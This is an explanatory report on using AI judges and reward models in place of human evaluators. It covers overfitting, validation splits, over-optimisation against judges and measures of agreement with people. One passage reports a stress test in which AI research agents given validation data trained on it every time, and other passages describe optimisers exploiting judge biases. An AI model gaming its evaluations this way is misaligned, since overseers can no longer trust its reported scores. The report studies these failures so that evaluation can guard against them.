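# AI Judges in Place of Human Evaluators: Overfitting and the Use of Validation Splits

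## What an AI judge is and where optimisation enters

An AI judge is a model or program that reads a piece of work and outputs a verdict meant to match the one a human evaluator would give. The work may be a chatbot's answer, a mathematical proof or a whole research paper. Most current judges use large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots, because an LLM can follow written grading instructions. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses of a judge's verdicts: comparing AI systems, filtering machine-written training data, and providing rewards for reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

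An AI judge is good to the extent that it predicts human labels, which are the verdicts people give. Developers use these labels to fit or check the judge. Problems begin with optimisation, because a developer can change either the judge or what it judges until the score looks good.

### Forms and outputs

One form of judge is a trained scorer, which researchers call a reward model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which of the two a person preferred. The model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and training pushes the preferred response's number above the other's. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) sets out the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

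$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 between the two scores gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The formula uses only the difference, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 7 means little by itself. Training minimises the average of $-\log p$ over the collected pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy, a measurable score used in place of the actual goal, and recommends checking it on comparisons kept out of training.

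A prompted language model can act as a judge without being trained for the task. The developer writes an instruction with a rubric (a list of criteria), adds the work to be judged and reads the verdict. With a typical template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developer asks for a rating from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning written before the number. With another, the developer shows the model two responses and asks which is better. Developers can also supply a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge may lack the relevant knowledge. The distinction between prompted models and trained scorers has become less clear. *RightDiff* (2026) lists a family of "generative reward models", which write a judgment before stating a preference.

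An agent program works in several steps. You et al. describe an ordinary prompted judge as a function $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is now the work itself and $C$ is whatever context the developer supplied, such as a rubric. The judge has no other evidence. By their definition, an agentic judge carries out checks and uses the results before it gives a verdict. It may run the code it is grading, or look up whether a drug dosage agrees with current prescribing information. Asking one model the same question five times and counting the votes does not meet this definition. Other researchers use "agent" more loosely, for any program that may call a model. In that sense, a judge that assesses papers by working through a checklist in stages is an agent program.

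Each of these forms can produce a binary verdict, a grade or a pairwise preference. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of programs that rewrite their own code, uses binary verdicts for research papers (accept or reject) and grades for solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems (0, 1, 6 or 7). The choice affects what an optimiser can learn. A binary verdict gives the same score to a response that narrowly fails and one that fails badly. A pairwise preference ranks two responses but doesn't show whether either is good.

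### Why developers replace people

Cost is the plainest reason to use an AI judge instead of people. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares three human raters, each paid 12 dollars an hour and spending one minute on an item, with a judge running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The raters cost about 60 cents per item. The judge costs about 1.7 cents, some 35 times less, and takes two seconds per verdict. The comparison leaves out the cost of recruiting and training the raters, and it assumes that ordinary workers can do the job in a minute. The gap widens where they cannot, since *Metric Match* (2026) puts expert labelling by oncologists at up to 500 dollars an hour, with some tasks taking several hours.

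Speed matters more when a training or search process uses the verdicts. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. Suppose a search tries 100 versions of a paper-writing program, and a person has to grade 100 papers from each. At one hour per paper, the grading would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

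A test suite can show whether a program works, and an answer key can show whether a multiple-choice answer is right, but some tasks have no checkable answer. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts executable checks like these with judges, which developers need because a substantial share of what AI agents do has no formal criterion of success. Peer review is one such task. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it has no objective ground truth, only reviewers' decisions. A judge fitted to those decisions also learns whatever is arbitrary in them.

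### Fitting a judge and optimising against it

An objective is the score that a training or search process is designed to raise. When developers fit a judge, they adjust it to match a fixed set of human labels, so the objective is agreement with those labels. Developers can also use a fixed judge to optimise another system, such as a writer, a chatbot or a theorem prover. The objective is then the judge's score, and no person has to look at the outputs.

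A single system can do both in turn. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with fitting. An LLM proposes a rubric for research papers, a second LLM scores every paper on each item, and a statistical model predicts from those scores how often other researchers will cite the paper within a year. The prediction error guides the next proposal. Citations stand in here for human verdicts, though Zhao and colleagues call them an imperfect measure.

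The finished rubric then becomes the objective. A "Rewriter" LLM revises a paper's text, the "Reviewer" LLM scores the new version on the rubric, and the search continues from the best-scoring version. This stage doesn't use citations, because a paper under revision has none yet, so any evidence that the revisions help must come from outside the loop. In an evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, human experts preferred the revised papers to the originals 79% of the time.

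The two processes can also run at the same time. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves a paper reviewer against real accept-or-reject decisions while evolving a paper writer against that reviewer. This pairing makes sense because there is no benchmark for writing, but there are human labels for reviewing.

People often use "overfitting" for two different problems. Overfitting to the labels occurs when a judge matches the human labels used to build it better than it matches new labels of the same kind. Over-optimisation against the judge occurs when a system's score from the judge keeps rising while its quality, as people see it, stalls or falls.

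A judge that has not overfitted can still be exploited. Suppose accepted papers tend to contain more tables of experiments than rejected ones, and a judge scores papers by counting tables. If the tendency holds across the field, the judge will do about as well on new papers as on old ones, so it has not overfitted. But a writing program optimised against it will learn to add tables. The link between tables and quality held for papers whose authors were not trying to raise the judge's score, so testing the judge on more such papers will never expose the problem.

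### The three splits in a paper judge

Zhang and colleagues' judge reads the full text of a machine-learning paper and predicts whether the conference accepted it. The labels are real decisions from two leading conferences, ICLR (2024 and 2025) and NeurIPS (2023 and 2024), and the judge's score is its accuracy, the share of decisions it predicts correctly. The experiment tests whether a program can reproduce human decisions, not whether it can write a useful review. To guard against overfitting to the labels, the researchers randomly divided the papers into training, validation and test splits of 100 papers each.

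One set of 100 papers would not be enough, because a program that stored the title and decision of every training paper and tossed a coin for anything else would score 100% on those papers and about 50% on new ones. Real judges overfit in subtler ways. For example, if most of the training papers on some topic happened to be rejections, a rule against that topic would raise training accuracy without improving accuracy on the next hundred papers.

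*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) contains a real case on a similar scale. Its authors labelled 540 model outputs by hand for faithfulness to the input data. They then repeatedly reworded a judge prompt, running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro, to bring its verdicts closer to the labels. DeepSeek's agreement with the labels, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.555 on those 540 items and 0.350 on 108 labelled items kept out of the tuning. Another model, Kimi, scored 0.712 on the tuning items and 0.711 on the others. The wording had been adjusted to correct DeepSeek's particular mistakes, which probably explains much of the difference, though 108 items is a small sample and some of the drop may be luck.

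The training papers are for improving the judge. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that "anything goes on the training set." Whoever edits the judge, whether a person or a program, may read these papers, see which decisions the judge got wrong, and write new rules in response.

The validation papers are for choosing between versions of the judge. Each version gets an accuracy on these 100 papers, and only that number should be reported. Iacob and colleagues enforce the same separation in their system, where the program that makes the edits can request results only on the training split, and the choice of which versions go forward depends only on validation scores. If the editor can see individual validation papers with their decisions, it can write rules to fit them, which in effect makes them training papers.

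In a stress test designed to induce overfitting, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gave AI research agents full access to the validation data on a range of machine-learning tasks. The agents trained on it every time, either by fine-tuning their models directly on validation samples or by mixing those samples into the training set. One task was to build a reward model, so the contaminated models included a judge. The test does not measure how often agents do this under normal conditions, but it shows that asking them not to train on validation data is a weaker safeguard than withholding it.

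The accuracy figure also leaks a little information. A judge whose true accuracy is 70% will usually score between 61% and 79% on a random hundred papers, so the best-scoring of many versions probably owes part of its lead to luck with those papers. *VERSE* (2026), which evolves the code around AI agents, uses validation results to guide later edits and to pick the final version. It warns that validation accuracy can then overstate test accuracy.

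The developer measures the chosen judge on the test papers once, after all choices are final. If a disappointing test accuracy leads them to pick a different version, they have used the test papers to choose the judge and have no unused papers left to measure it.

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) reports an experiment with an agent that builds up written guidance for simulated household tasks. When the agent chose its guidance using the same tasks that had shaped it, it scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the test tasks. When it chose using a separate validation split, it scored 67.3% on the test tasks. The agent was barely worse without the split, but anyone looking only at its selection score would have thought it was perfect.

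### Evolutionary search

Zhang and colleagues improved their paper judge with evolutionary search, which keeps an archive of candidate programs and their scores. In each round, a parent selection rule picks one or more programs from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The search then makes a modified copy of each parent, called the child, and scores it. Any child that runs joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak program may lead to a strong one several generations later. In *Hyperagents*, the parent program itself writes the modification. The paper judge started as a single call to a language model, whose answers were not in the required format, and evolved into a program with several stages, checklists and explicit decision rules.

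Such a search optimises heavily for whatever score it uses. *DarwinX* (2026) evolved agents on computer-terminal tasks, where an automatic check rather than an AI judge decides success. The score on the tasks used in the search rose from 0.505 to 1.000, but the final agent passed only 68.3% of the held-out tasks. Zhang and colleagues expected AI judges to be especially prone to this kind of overfitting. They chose parents by their scores on a validation split for the paper judge and the mathematics grader, but used no validation split for their coding agents.

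A validation split drawn from the same conferences as the training papers contains nothing that an author or a program wrote to score well with this judge. Evidence on AI judges therefore has to cover both whether the judge matches people on new items and whether it still matches them on outputs made to score well with it.

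## How agreement between a judge and people is measured

Developers find out whether a judge matches people on new items by running it on items that already have human labels and comparing the two sets of verdicts. They can score the agreement in several ways, and a judge can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Agreement on single items

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. The accuracy of the paper judge in *Hyperagents* is a percentage agreement. The measure is easy to understand, but it misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. If people reject 70 of 100 papers, a judge that rejects every paper will agree with them 70% of the time.

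Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing the judge's accuracy separately for each human verdict and averaging the results. The judge that always rejects is right about all the rejected papers and none of the accepted ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing at random would get on average.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

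Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people decided independently, each keeping their usual rates of accepting and rejecting. The judge in the example rejects 100% of papers and people reject 70%, so $p_e = 1.0 \times 0.7 + 0 \times 0.3 = 0.7$. The observed agreement is also 0.7, so kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

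Now take a more selective judge that accepts 30 of the papers, 15 of which people also accepted. It makes 30 mistakes, so its percentage agreement is 70% as well, but the other two measures show that it has learned something:

| Judge | Percentage agreement | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 70% | 50% | 0 |
| Accepts 30 papers, 15 of them correctly | 70% | 64% | 0.29 |

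Grades need a further adjustment, because giving a proof 6 points instead of 7 is a smaller mistake than giving it 0. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more heavily, often by the square of the distance between the two grades. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an AI judge scored 135 items on a five-level scale. It matched the experts' combined score exactly on 66.7% of them and was within one level on 98.5%, with a weighted kappa of 0.84.

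Kappa can also be very low even when raters agree on most items. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports strong raw agreement among three human annotators but chance-corrected coefficients of only 0.09 to 0.14. This can happen when most verdicts fall into one category. If two people each approve 95% of items, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of about 0.05. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the percentage agreement and the frequency of each verdict.

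For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation, which measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the judge and people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's rho is an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks. A constant error doesn't affect any of these measures, so a judge that gives every essay two points more than people do still correlates perfectly with them, even though their scores never match. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also reached human-level agreement by Cohen's kappa.

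### Agreement on the ranking of whole systems

A judge can rank chatbots correctly even when it is unreliable on individual comparisons. Suppose users prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in 60% of comparisons, and a judge matches the user's vote 65% of the time, whichever chatbot the user chose. The judge will prefer A in $0.60 \times 0.65 + 0.40 \times 0.35 = 53\%$ of comparisons. This lead is smaller than the one users gave A, but over enough comparisons the judge will still rank A first.

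This works only if the judge's mistakes are spread evenly. If B's answers are longer and the judge scores longer answers higher, more comparisons will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran five AI judges on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 with the users' votes, but its ranking of the nine chatbots had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the users' ranking, meaning it reversed just two of the 36 pairs of chatbots. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, with 15 pairs reversed.

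Before collecting the results, Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, because earlier work suggested that rankings usually agree even when agreement on single items is poor. The median was 0.67, though with only nine chatbots, a few reversed pairs can change tau a lot. Collecting more verdicts would not have corrected the errors of the worst judge, GPT-6 Luna. On 16 of the 23 pairs where users clearly preferred one chatbot, samples of up to 100 of its verdicts did not reliably match that preference.

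The kappas may also be low because each comparison had only one user's vote. When three of the judges all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the user 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. This could be because the judges share a bias or because the user made an unusual choice, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell which.

### The ceiling that human disagreement sets

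If people disagree with each other, no judge can agree with all of them. There are unusually good measurements of this disagreement for conference papers, because the organisers of NeurIPS have twice had two committees decide on the same papers. NeurIPS is one of the conferences that supplied labels for the *Hyperagents* paper judge.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the experiment they ran as organisers in 2014. They randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and randomly split the reviewers into two groups, which reviewed those papers independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger version from 2021. The organisers duplicated 10% of the submissions, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for those papers, and randomly split the reviewers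 between the two copies. They did not tell the reviewers about the experiment.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one committee only | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Cohen's kappa, from these counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 580 papers in the last column include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The organisers counted these as agreement. Leaving them out raises the share of split decisions to 26.6%.

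The results show how little percentage agreement can mean. In 2014 the second committee agreed with the first on 123 of the 166 papers. A program that rejected every paper without reading it would also have agreed with the first committee on 123. Kappa was 0.33 for the second committee and would have been 0 for the program.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual reviewers' opinions. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as reviewers generally saw it, the reviewer's overall harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's particular view of that paper. After they removed harshness and leniency, the other two parts contributed almost equally to the variation in scores. A judge can learn the shared part from past papers, but not the particular views of reviewers it has no data on.

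### Why a judge can exceed agreement between people

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, although people sometimes treat human agreement as the highest score a judge can reach. Suppose that 80% of the committees a conference might appoint would accept a certain paper. Two randomly chosen committees will agree on it with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. A judge that accepts every paper of this kind will agree with a randomly chosen committee 80% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. The judge does better than a second committee because it always gives the more common verdict, while the second committee's verdict varies by chance.

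The difference grows when researchers compare the judge with an average or a majority, because individual raters' quirks partly cancel out. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used a dataset of 1,600 machine-written summaries, each rated by three experts. For coherence, the correlation between two experts' ratings was about 0.56, and the highest expected correlation between any judge and the average of the three experts was 0.89. A judge with a correlation of 0.70 with that average would thus exceed the agreement between two experts but still be well below the maximum.

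A fair comparison measures the judge and the person against the same target. The largest judge that Narayanan tested correlated at 0.57 with the average coherence rating, while one expert's ratings correlated at 0.72 with the average of the other two, so the judge was clearly worse than an expert. Comparing the judge's 0.57 with the 0.56 correlation between two experts would make them look equal. The study of scientific laws makes this second kind of comparison, which favors the judge. It compares the kappa between its judge and the combined label of five experts with the kappas between pairs of experts.

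The choice of people matters at least as much. Five crowdworkers also rated the same summaries. The judge whose ratings correlated at 0.55 with the experts', averaged over four qualities, correlated at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were not answering at random. They agreed about something that the experts were not rating. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point about peer review. If two committees both chose papers by the number of references, their decisions would be consistent but not correct.

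### Sampling error

Even with reliable labels, a judge's measured accuracy depends on which items happen to be in the sample. If the true accuracy is $p$ and there are $n$ randomly chosen items, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a judge with 60% accuracy on 100 papers, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100} = 0.049$, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 50% to 70%. The judge's true accuracy may therefore be close to 70%, or little better than a coin toss on a balanced set. Halving the standard error takes four times as many papers.

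The difference between two judges' scores is also uncertain. If two judges each score around 60% on separate samples of 100 papers, the standard error of the difference is about 6.9 points. Using the same papers for both usually reduces it, because both judges tend to get the hard papers wrong. If exactly one judge is right on 20 of the 100 papers, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so a lead of four points is weak evidence that one judge is better. These figures apply to judges the developer picked in advance, and choosing the best of many scores adds further error.

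### Testing whether a judge may replace a person

None of these measures gives a threshold at which a judge is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It compares the judge with each human annotator in turn, using the other annotators as the standard.

1. At least three people label a sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels the same items.
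2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the person set aside.
3. They calculate $\rho^f$, the proportion of items on which the judge matched the remaining people at least as well as the person did. They also calculate $\rho^h$, the proportion on which the person matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count towards both.
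4. They test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. They repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 papers the judge does better than an expert on 15, the expert does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins comfortably even though the expert did slightly better. With the 0.1 meant for crowdworkers, the same results would not be significant and the judge would lose. A judge that passes is good enough for its price, given an allowance that the researchers choose.

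The best possible judge under this test gives the majority verdict on every item, or the mean when the labels are numbers. This is consistent with the committee example, where the judge gained by giving the more common verdict.

The test requires the same people to label the whole sample, which often isn't possible when each person contributes only a few labels. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item and measures how well they agree across the sample, then replaces one label per item with the judge's verdict and measures agreement again. It repeats this many times on resampled items, and the judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than a set allowance, 10% by default.

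Omar and colleagues could check their test against known correct answers on one image dataset. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average human annotator passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 95 of 201 cases when each used its best prompting method, so a developer can't assume that a judge will pass on a new task.

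When people hardly agree, a judge will probably fail the original test because the remaining annotators are too inconsistent to serve as a standard. The newer test's allowance grows with human disagreement. In simulations, even a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 (on a scale where, as with kappa, 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the newer test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

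### Unstable verdicts and multiple reasonable verdicts

A more basic objection is that a human label may not record a settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that small changes in wording can change the answer. If ratings of chatbots are like this, a judge that matches them closely has partly learned responses that the same people might not give if asked again.

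Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One annotator rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In a dataset about harmful requests, they compared each person's ratings of two requests that had the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. These percentages come from only three pairs of requests, so they are a poor estimate of how common such inconsistency is.

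Such variation was not random in this dataset, so averaging over many people would not remove it. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. They also do not show that filtering annotators would produce better reward models.

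A person can also consistently think that more than one verdict is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the instructions force such a person to choose one. Suppose a person and a judge both think a comment could reasonably count as toxic or not toxic. If the person chooses "not toxic" and the judge chooses "toxic", kappa counts a disagreement even though they have the same view. Two raters with different views can also give the same answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the forced choices alone can't reveal which verdicts people found reasonable, unless the instructions specify how to choose when more than one is.

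This can lead developers to choose the wrong judge. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by standard agreement measures performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by a measure that allowed for several reasonable verdicts. The size of that gap is uncertain because people in the datasets had to choose a single verdict, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate how often they would also have accepted another.

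Both groups suggest better measurements. To detect unstable verdicts, researchers can give some items to the same person twice, reword them, or change the order of the answers. A person's agreement with their own earlier verdicts then shows the most a judge could predict. Researchers need interviews or a statistical comparison of groups to detect that two people consistently understand "helpful" differently, because repetition will not reveal it.

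Where several verdicts are reasonable, the simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and explain when to use it. Researchers can also ask people to mark every verdict they consider reasonable, and ask the judge the same question several times. Suppose 50% of people include "toxic" for a comment and 80% include "not toxic", while the judge includes "toxic" in 60% of its answers and "not toxic" in 70%. The squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, and averaging this error over all items gives a score for the judge. If a project already has a large set of forced choices, researchers can collect both forced choices and lists of reasonable verdicts for about 100 items, then use them to roughly correct the rest.

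Conference decisions are also forced choices. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, area chairs recommended a decision on each paper and marked whether that recommendation could move up or down. The share of split decisions fell from 23.0% to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted an acceptance and a rejection as consistent if such a mark allowed it. Almost a third of the apparent disagreement concerned papers that at least one area chair had considered borderline.

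## How closely judges match people on conversation and general writing

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people about chatbots' answers more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. Researchers still cite this figure in 2026, although it excludes comparisons that were ties.

### MT-Bench and the exclusion of ties

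MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Six chatbots answered them, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model without any chat training. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers, and GPT-4 compared the same pairs. GPT-4 saw every pair twice, with the order swapped. If it chose a different answer the second time, Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie. On the first question of each conversation, the rates of agreement were:

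| | All votes | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

Leaving out ties removed about a third of the comparisons in each of the first two rows. Some of these were pairs that a person or GPT-4 rated equally good. Others were pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, so the 85% figure doesn't count one of the judge's main errors. GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than a second person did in both columns, but a judge can achieve this just by giving the more common verdict. On the follow-up questions, with ties included, GPT-4 agreed slightly less often (66% against 67%).

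Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the chatbots. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on chatbots of similar quality and nearly 100% of the time on those furthest apart, so including weak chatbots such as LLaMA-13B raised the average. A search that compares successive versions of one program will mostly compare versions of similar quality, where agreement was lower.

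### Agreement across tasks

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested whether such agreement extends to other tasks. Their benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already rated. They gave 11 models the raters' original instructions where these were available. They then calculated Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's rho for graded scores. The best model overall, GPT-4o, averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a rho of 0.50, with large differences between datasets:

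| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | One person against the combined human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Generated recipes | rho | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | rho | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Conversation (Topical Chat) | rho | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Conversation (Persona Chat) | rho | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

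GPT-4o was about as good as a person at checking summaries and much worse at rating conversation. On safety it agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Some models refused to rate unsafe material, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable responses with random ones, which lowers some of the scores. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help.

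In Bavaresco and colleagues' study, all the models matched non-experts better than experts on graded ratings. Narayanan found the opposite with a judge that tracked experts' ratings of summaries but had almost no correlation with crowdworkers' ratings. The two findings may be compatible. Narayanan's two groups rated the same summaries, but Bavaresco and colleagues averaged over different datasets, so the gap they found between experts and non-experts may partly reflect differences between tasks. A weak judge does not explain Narayanan's result, because the experts' average rating predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, and making the judge 64 times larger did not help.

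The models in JUDGE-BENCH date from 2024 or earlier. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. They used the human votes from MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer. Their kappas for six of the judges were:

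| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 matches human judgments hardly better than GPT-4o, which is nearly two years older. Even the original GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.49 if chance agreement is one third. The same calculation gives a kappa of roughly 0.45 between two people. Judges may therefore be close to the limit that human disagreement sets on these questions.

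JudgeBench separates the judges much better because it tests whether they can recognise a correct answer, which is a different skill from sharing people's preferences. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A wrong answer can also mislead a judge about a problem it can solve. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved each question separately and was then given its own solution as a reference.

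Percentage agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. With a chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but the judges with that percentage had kappas of about 0.5. The percentages exclude comparisons that people called ties, while the kappas appear to include them, and this difference probably accounts for most of the gap.

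Two comparisons from October 2026 look better for the judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had people rate about 1,000 machine-written sentences for sentiment or toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7, with 10 or 15 raters per sentence. Ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the same sentences using various prompts and scales. A judge's average rating typically differed from the human average by 0.11 points. On single sentences, the difference averaged 0.37 points for sentiment and usually exceeded 0.5 for toxicity. The task is easier than choosing between two long answers, and the sentences varied widely in tone by design, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

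In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 matched the majority of five human experts on 89.3% of 140 cases taken from recorded conversations, while the experts matched one another on 77% to 88%. This comparison favours the judge because it was compared with a majority and the experts were compared with individuals. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) compared judges with people on equal terms, using software texts such as commit messages. The best judges from earlier studies scored below people overall.

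### Random and systematic error

Agreement figures combine errors that have very different consequences. Suppose that a judge's score for each item equals the human score plus a constant $b$ plus a random error of typical size $\sigma$. Over $n$ items, the error in the judge's average is about

$$b \pm \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Averaging over more items reduces the random error but leaves $b$ unchanged. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, judges using a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to the 1–7 scale, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. If the random error on one sentence were 0.6 points, averaging over the 521 toxicity sentences would reduce it to 0.03 points, but the 0.31-point overrating would remain. More detailed prompts reduced the overrating.

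A judge's error doesn't change a ranking if it is the same for every response, but it can if it depends on a response's length or author. An optimiser can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, but it can't exploit random error.

Much of the case for AI judges depends on how accurate their judgments are when averaged over many items. In the MT-Bench experiment, the chatbots' win rates under the AI judges closely followed their win rates under people. Narayanan's summaries came from 16 systems, and differences between the systems explained 40% of the variation in the largest judge's scores (37% after correcting for summary length). They explained 27% of the variation in the experts' scores and only 1% in the crowdworkers', so the crowdworkers' ratings were almost useless for ranking the systems.

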